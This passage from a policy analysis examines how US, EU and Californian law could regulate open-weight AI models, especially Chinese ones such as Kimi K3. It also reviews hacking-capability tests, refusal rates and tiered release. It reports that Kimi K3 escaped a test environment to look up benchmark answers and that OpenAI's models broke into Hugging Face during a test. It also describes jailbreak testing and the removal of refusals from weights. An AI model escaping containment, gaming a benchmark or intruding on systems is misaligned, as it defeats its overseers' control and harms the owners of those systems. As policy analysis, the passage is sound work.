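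An agreement that only sold a finished file might still be protected by IEEPA's exemption, which covers commercial imports as well as free ones. But the Treasury Department's sanctions rules do not extend the exemption to material that doesn't exist yet, or to services such as marketing. If Moonshot promised a host technical help or early access to its next model, the government could block that promise more easily than it could block permission to use weights that are already public.

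A host might also drop the contract and keep serving the model. If Henderson and Lemley are right that nobody owns a copyright in weights, a host that had never accepted Moonshot's terms could argue that it needed no permission. The government would then have no transaction with Moonshot to block and would again have to rely on its power over the download itself. Large cloud companies would probably not take that risk for one model, but a small one might.

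Regulating through contracts also creates an awkward incentive for developers to attach fewer terms to their models. A Chinese developer that releases its model under the MIT license has no agreements with American hosts, which leaves regulators fewer contracts to use than they have with Moonshot. The developers that try hardest to control who profits from their models would therefore be the easiest to shut out.

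### The measures against Chinese models

The Trump administration considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign companies. It also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Two security offices considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using the models. The White House considered an executive order that would have allowed companies to host the models only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach.

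Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. The hosting order would have used hosts as enforcers most directly, but it might have amounted to a ban. No host can guarantee that a model with trillions of weights is secure, and few would accept unlimited liability for a product that earns them a thin margin.

In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. K3's release the next month revived the debate. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the ideas officials then floated, including an emergency declaration under IEEPA, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, disclosure requirements and warning letters from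 financial regulators.

The administration's public position softened. Notebookcheck noted that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was defending open models within days of the first reports. But officials had not abandoned the idea of restrictions. On August 5, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the question "far from resolved."

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had neither put a Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. In September, however, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning about Chinese developers, similar to the advisory that officials had stopped in 2025.

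An Entity List entry might do less than these debates suggest. The list mainly restricts what companies may send to a listed firm, and someone who downloads a model sends the firm almost nothing. Just Security's earlier article calls the use of export controls against imports "puzzling." The Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025, but another Just Security article reports that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models.

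| Measure | Effect on a host that needs a contract with Moonshot | Effect on a company running downloaded weights for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions under IEEPA | Would probably block the contract | Doubtful, because of the exemption for information |
| Entity List | Limits the technology the host may send Moonshot | Little direct effect |
| The 2025 draft order on hosting | Host must guarantee security and accept liability | None, unless it also serves outsiders |
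| Ban in federal contract work | Loses customers that need the model for federal work | Can't use the model for that work |

Threats can change behavior without any formal rule. A person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that the real process was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and pointed to procurement rules, possible Entity List entries and public pressure on American users. A bank may choose a slightly worse American model over K3 to avoid having to replace K3 a year later.

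### Federal contracts

As a customer, the government can decline to buy software built on a Chinese model without proving that it could ban the model for everyone. In November 2026, the House committees proposed barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees' 12 recommendations, which also cover other uses, are not law.

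Congress had been working on narrower bans. In June 2025 the leaders of the House's China committee proposed barring federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). A bill from Senator Cassidy's office (2025) would have stopped contractors from using DeepSeek's application, or any successor application or service from its owner, in federal work. It would have allowed waivers for research and some national security purposes. Congress then restricted DeepSeek's AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which covers only the Pentagon.

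Whether such bans cover open weights depends on their wording. A contractor that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers could argue that it uses neither DeepSeek's application nor its service. A ban on models "developed in China" would close that gap, but it may not be clear whether the ban covers derivatives such as Cursor's Composer 2. A contractor's programmers could easily have used that model in its first days without knowing that it was derived from Kimi.

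The House committees also recommended an AI bill of materials, which would help contractors find out what they are using. It would have to rely heavily on suppliers' honesty, since most uploaders to Hugging Face don't name a base model. But a supplier that lied to win a federal contract could face fraud penalties, which gives it a stronger reason to be accurate than an uploader usually has.

An American host can keep a customer's data out of China, but that doesn't address all of officials' concerns. Just Security cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The model could do this on any server, so a rule that only restricts where data goes wouldn't prevent it.

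A broad ban could also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in 2026, Hugging Face tried to use a closed American model to analyze the intrusion, but the model's safeguards treated the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then successfully used Zhipu's GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own servers. A federal contractor in the same position would need a waiver within hours, so a sensible ban would include an exception for emergencies.

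### Laws that work through license terms

Governments can also influence what developers put in their licenses. NTIA's 2024 report on open weights raised the option of government review of model licenses. The agency did not recommend restricting open weights at the time, and advised the government to gather evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. A reviewer could have caught simple defects, such as a usage policy for Qwen that the Apache license doesn't make binding. Review would not help enforcement unless the agency could also sue or make the developer sue. The administration's 2026 voluntary testing program concerns models, and officials have not described license review as part of it.

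California's AI Transparency Act goes further by making a license term compulsory. It applies to developers of image, video or audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Their systems must add hidden markings that identify content as AI-generated. If they license a system, the contract must require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add those markings. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A 2025 amendment delayed the law's start from January to August 2, 2026.

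This duty is hard to combine with the usual open licenses. Apache 2.0 and OpenRAIL-M both grant irrevocable permission, so a developer that used either one unchanged could not revoke the license. To comply, it would need different terms and would have to find out who had removed the markings. Users of the original Stable Diffusion code could turn off the watermark by deleting a single line.

The 2025 amendment therefore also covers repositories. From January 1, 2027, a site that offers weights or source code for download may not knowingly make available a generator that lacks the required markings. The state can then pursue the site when it can't find the person who altered the model. The word "knowingly" limits the duty, because Hugging Face hosts millions of models and may not learn about a missing watermark until someone complains.

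The European Union rewards open licensing instead of requiring a particular license term. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act exempts developers from these duties if they publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source license. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

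The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain which license restrictions disqualify a model from the exemption. A license doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or noncommercial use, forbids redistribution, sets a threshold based on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for some uses. Llama 4's limit of 700 million users and K3's clause on hosts therefore appear to disqualify their models. A license may still require users to give credit or keep derivatives under similar terms.

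Unlike the Open Source Initiative, the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer could probably forbid using its model for help with biological weapons and keep the exemption, although the Initiative would no longer consider the model open source. BigScience's ban on all medical advice would be harder to defend as proportionate.

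The exemption offers little to the developers that matter most here, because it doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk," a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks whatever license they choose. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining developers in August 2026. For a company like Mistral, the money it can earn from commercial licenses will usually outweigh the paperwork the exemption would save on its smaller models.

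### The export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government used a different power, export controls, against closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June 12 Commerce Department order that required Anthropic to get a license before exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Access resumed on July 1.

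Export law already treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The order was new in applying that idea to people who only use a model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of these laws. Anthropic's customers received only answers from its servers, never the weights, so it is unclear what the company was exporting.

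The department relied partly on a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the department's letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also suggests that Anthropic has a plausible defense under an exception for software that is already widely available. It compares this exception to the one for informational materials in sanctions law, since both protect free access to information.

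The exception fits published weights much better than a paid service. Anyone can download Muse-Glimmer, so requiring Meta to license each export would control very little. An earlier export rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, explicitly exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. It restricted exports of weights for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In much of the world, only approved companies could store these weights, and only in data centers that met strict security standards. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

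Under this approach, a developer could in principle escape export controls by publishing its model. The government might try to block publication, but that would raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965, requiring the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove there that the film was unprotected. A similar procedure for weights would give an agency a few weeks to test a model, but would not let it delay publication indefinitely.

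### Government access before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to a limited group that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. That description seems fair, since a company has little freedom to refuse when the government has just shut off a competitor's models.

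The administration has not published the framework. Axios reports that companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that the text does not restrict open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," because it depends on developers' cooperation.

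The exemption, read literally, begins at release, so an American developer could still submit an open-weight model beforehand. A review would be most useful then, since the developer can't fix copies that people have already saved. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including open models in the review. One objection is that users can remove the safeguards afterward, sometimes in minutes. The article replies that people can also weaken a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. This is only partly convincing, because a company can inspect fine-tuning on its own servers. Reviewers could better address the objection by testing an open model with its refusals already removed.

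Just Security proposes making access to the American market depend on such tests, for open and closed models from any country. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has already done a preliminary analysis of K3, so testing doesn't require the developer's cooperation once the weights are public. If a model failed, the government could enforce its exclusion against hosts and federal contractors, but would have much more trouble doing so for a model small enough to run on a laptop.

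China already requires developers to submit a model for review before offering it to the Chinese public, though that review concerns the content of the model's answers. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) discusses reports that Beijing is also considering limits on exports of its most advanced models. Under such limits, American hosts could keep running the K3 weights they already have but might never get the next Kimi model.

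## The dispute over releasing frontier weights

Reports in July 2026 that the US government might restrict Kimi K3 prompted an open letter in defense of open-weight models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, shared it on July 24. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, and Microsoft later counted more than 270. OpenAI and Google signed but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a reply on July 27. Neither Amodei nor the signatories proposed license conditions to prevent misuse.

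### The case for release

The signatories' main economic argument is that organizations can build on an advanced model without training one or paying a frontier developer for every task. A factory could run a cheap, specialized model for routine work and pay for a leading closed model only when it needed one. Competition would also spread to the companies that host models and build products on them. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Michele Catasta of Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, as welcoming "some price pressure" from Chinese models.

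Users of open-weight models also gain privacy and control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that people can run such a model without sending data to its developer, and that the developer can't later change or retire their copy. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 to comply with an export order, its customers lost access to them for weeks. A company running downloaded weights on its own servers would have kept working.

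One argument for releasing weights is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites the example of Hugging Face, which relied on the open-weight GLM-5.2 after Claude refused much of the work of investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models.

Brookings also warns that a few dominant closed developers could gain too much power, including over the agencies that regulate them. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gives examples of people who have avoided depending on such companies. Farmers in East Africa photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It uses a license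 that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so even this example of independence relies partly on license conditions.

Most of these benefits don't require a frontier model. The cassava model fits on a phone, and a rule covering only the most capable models would not affect it. But the arguments about price and defense depend on strong open models. A weak model would put little pressure on Anthropic's prices and might not have helped Hugging Face.

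Forlini doubts that the signatories are motivated only by principle. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Replit wants cheaper models for its products. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells access to closed models that compete with K3. These interests are a good reason to check both sides' claims against evidence.

### The case against unrestricted release

The signatories concede that a developer can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. UK AISI therefore considers the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible when an open-weight model has dangerous capabilities. Safeguards can also fail by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the damage.

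A model can also cause harm without being told to. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI's closed models did something worse when they broke into Hugging Face, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent such behavior. But OpenAI can retrain or shut down its models, while Moonshot can't correct the copies of K3 that other people hold.

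Some people have accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated such a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He opposes barring American companies from using Chinese models because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to use them for crime, so this ban would mainly protect US developers from competition. He wants the government to keep powerful chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed.

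Amodei doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails mandatory testing. If its developer could not release it, the requirement could prevent the release of some open-weight models. His position is compatible with that, but not with a ban on all open-weight models.

Amodei also rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years at best. But a software company can sometimes send a fix to millions of computers in a day. The letter's argument about defenders is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, which the signatories don't discuss.

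Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, object instead to where a model comes from. In a letter to Airbnb in April, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the China committee warned that Chinese models present three categories of severe risk, the first of which is censorship and manipulation of their answers. In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen granted that such models may cost less and allow more customization. An American open-weight model would avoid the concern about Chinese censorship, but a criminal could misuse it just as easily.

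### Marginal risk

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare an open-weight model with. Marginal risk is the harm that open weights add beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools. It is small for scam emails, which people can write themselves or get a closed model to write. It would be much larger for a model that could break into a hospital's network if closed models reliably refused to do so. A full estimate would also subtract the harm from attacks that defenders used the open model to prevent.

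NTIA applied this standard in July 2024, when it decided against recommending restrictions on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions then or to rule out future ones.

The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model depends on what else is available. A release adds less risk if another developer has already published an equally capable model, and more if closed developers strengthen their safeguards, because fewer people can then get the same help elsewhere.

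Comparing each new model only with those already available gives developers an excuse. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each publish a model slightly better at hacking than the last. Each can truthfully claim that its release added little, although the ten together added a great deal. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the day of NTIA's report.

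### How far open models trail closed ones

The shorter the gap between an ability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in a model anyone can download, the less time defenders have to prepare. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI put this gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

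Other measures give different answers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). UK AISI has tested hacking in particular, and Barry gives a newer estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

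| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

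The general figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The gap is also wider for some kinds of work. Mozilla reports that on a test that required finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

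The lag Raschka measures grows each day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. He compares only models available to the public, so the gap to the models the leading laboratories use internally could be larger.

UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its 2026 result shows open models catching up. But the institute warned that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen in April 2026, and that it couldn't predict whether open models would match them as quickly. Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of UK AISI's range, which could mean the gap stopped shrinking, but Barry and the institute used different tests.

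### Hacking ability

How far an open model trails the frontier does not determine how dangerous it is. A model six months behind may be harmless one year, while a newer one with the same lag may be able to attack a company the next.

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company. The institutes concluded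 that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone had given it initial access.

K3 did worse at developing exploits, which are working attacks on particular software flaws. The most serious kind lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. K3 didn't produce an exploit of this kind for any of 41 flaws, while the leading closed models did so for an average of 20.

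By October, another open-weight model was producing working exploits. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update that contains them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had signed the July letter, which argues that open models help many teams find and repair flaws. In this case the developers had already repaired the flaws, and the danger came from the delay before users got the update.

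Price is unlikely to stop many attackers. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### Refusals and documented misuse

Government testers have also measured how often open models comply with malicious requests. The largest difference came in 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models, according to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to.

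CAISI's later results for GLM-5.2 were better. It refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers tried to get around its safeguards. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks in the joint tests.

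Refusing every exploit task would hinder defenders, who do the same work to learn which flaws are serious. Hugging Face had this problem with Claude. The developer of a closed model can partly solve it by checking who its customers are and allowing approved defenders to do more, but the developer of an open-weight model has to choose one set of refusals for everyone.

All these results concern models as their developers released them. CAISI calls its figures a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because someone running the weights can remove the refusals altogether. A refusal rate therefore shows how well a model resists casual misuse, but the risk from a determined attacker depends on what the model can do without its refusals.

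There is less evidence of actual harm. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, and warned against treating this as proof of safety. The best-documented harms, such as the sexual images behind San Francisco's lawsuit, are smaller in scale but serious for the people affected. Özcan and colleagues also cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models.

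Counts of known cases probably understate misuse of open-weight models. Anthropic may have a record of a criminal's conversation with Claude and can report it, but if the criminal runs a downloaded model offline, investigators may never learn which model was used, or even that one was used.

NTIA's conclusion that the evidence was insufficient is therefore harder to defend for hacking than it was in 2024. Open models can now do things that would have taken a skilled attacker days, and some American closed models refuse requests that DeepSeek's model answered. This makes a higher marginal risk likely, but it doesn't show how much harm has resulted. For biology, refusal rates are weak evidence of whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon, and CAISI didn't check the accuracy of the biology answers it collected.

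### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how openly to share each model based on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety, rather than releasing everything or nothing. A developer would publish the weights only if it had credible evidence that it could keep the risks under control, and would otherwise restrict access.

Evaluators could test a model with its refusals removed and compare it with what was already available. If the model added little, the developer could publish the weights. If it added a worrying amount of hacking ability, the developer could offer it through its own servers for a few months while software companies used it to find and fix flaws. The developer might never publish the weights of a model that gave substantial help with biological weapons, because vulnerability to those weapons can't be fixed quickly.

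The lag between closed and open models makes such a system more practical. Open models may match the abilities of today's leading closed models within about half a year. UK AISI describes this period as preparation time for defenders. Regulators could also use it to decide which abilities should delay an open release, before a particular company has money at stake.

The weakest part of the proposal is the phrase "demonstrated safety." A test can show that a model is dangerous, but a good result may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. UK AISI believes it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Users may also improve a model by fine-tuning it after release. A regulator could demand a wide safety margin, which would delay many harmless models, or accept a narrow one and occasionally make an irreversible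 mistake.

Just Security proposes the simpler approach of holding open and closed models to the same tests. The tests would cover backdoors and resistance to manipulation, among other things, and any model that passed would count as safe. This would treat developers equally, but fine-tuning could remove an open-weight model's resistance to manipulation after it passed, so the same score would be less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one.

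### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can also reduce a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3. It then used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the model with a version whose training included that material. Constantin reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks and the other version solved 90.5%.

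Unlike a license, this measure affects everyone who downloads the model, including people who never read the terms. It also doesn't depend on refusals that users can remove.

The effect was modest, though. The original K3 had solved 33.3% of the same tasks, so the additional training would have raised the score by 57.2 points without the cuts. Removing the material prevented only 9.5 points of that increase, or about a sixth, probably because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing one. A developer that wanted to make a model much worse at hacking might also have to make it worse at programming.

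Moonshot gave up little coding ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the released model 65.7% on a difficult test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Other developers could make similar cuts and still have a competitive product.

Removing dangerous material might work better in biology, where some of the most dangerous knowledge is specialized and less tied to skills ordinary users need. But anyone with the weights can train the model on new data, so a well-funded group might restore some of what the developer left out. Amodei mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as another promising way to make open-weight models safer.

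### What a license adds in three cases

The first case is a criminal who wants to break into companies and demand ransom. This person already risks prison, so the threat of losing a license would not deter them. A use restriction might help indirectly by giving the developer grounds to demand that websites take down altered copies, but a criminal willing to spend a few thousand dollars can alter the model themselves. Moonshot's cuts would make the criminal's copy of K3.1 Pro somewhat less capable, which no license term could do.

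A license could help if the criminal instead used a hosting service whose agreement with the developer required it to report attacks. The criminal could still rent bare servers, but that takes more skill and money, and some people would give up or make a mistake.

The second case is a large company with lawyers, where use of a model is much easier to discover. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the committees began their inquiry with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. The model's developer can also write to such a company, and the company's lawyers will usually want it to comply with the license or choose another model.

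Amodei's objection to a ban also applies to using license terms to prevent attacks, because a legitimate company is unlikely to attack anyone. A license would do more to reduce accidents, for example by requiring licensees to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning, but current licenses mostly require payment or credit from large companies.

The third case is a laboratory working for a rival government. Meta's license prohibits military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used the model anyway, and Meta probably couldn't stop a foreign army with a lawsuit. Özcan and colleagues treat the episode as evidence that what people can technically do with the weights matters more than what the license forbids.

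Amodei thinks it matters little whether a rival's most dangerous model has open weights, since a government could train one in secret and give it only to its armed forces. For a state with laboratories as strong as China's, downloading another country's model may save only some time and money. A government that can't train a leading model itself would gain much more. It could still download weights published with a ban on military use, but it would have to steal weights that were withheld.

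### When other developers release comparable models

One developer's caution has less effect if an attacker can choose another model. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks in the same hacking test, 4.7 points more than K3.1 Pro. If these were the two best open models for the purpose, Moonshot's cuts lowered the best score available to an attacker from 90.5% to 85.7%. If another open model did better than DeepSeek's, the reduction was even smaller.

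License terms have the same limit, because companies can avoid them by switching models. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, were about three months apart in early December 2026. Other Chinese models may well have been closer.

A delay of a few weeks can still be useful. In the Firefox experiment, users were in danger only until they received the update, so briefly delaying the release of a model that could build such attacks would give Mozilla time to speed up its updates. A short delay would do much less against a biological threat.

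Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Common rules would address this better than individual licenses, but they would have to cover both American and Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because an engineered epidemic would threaten China too.
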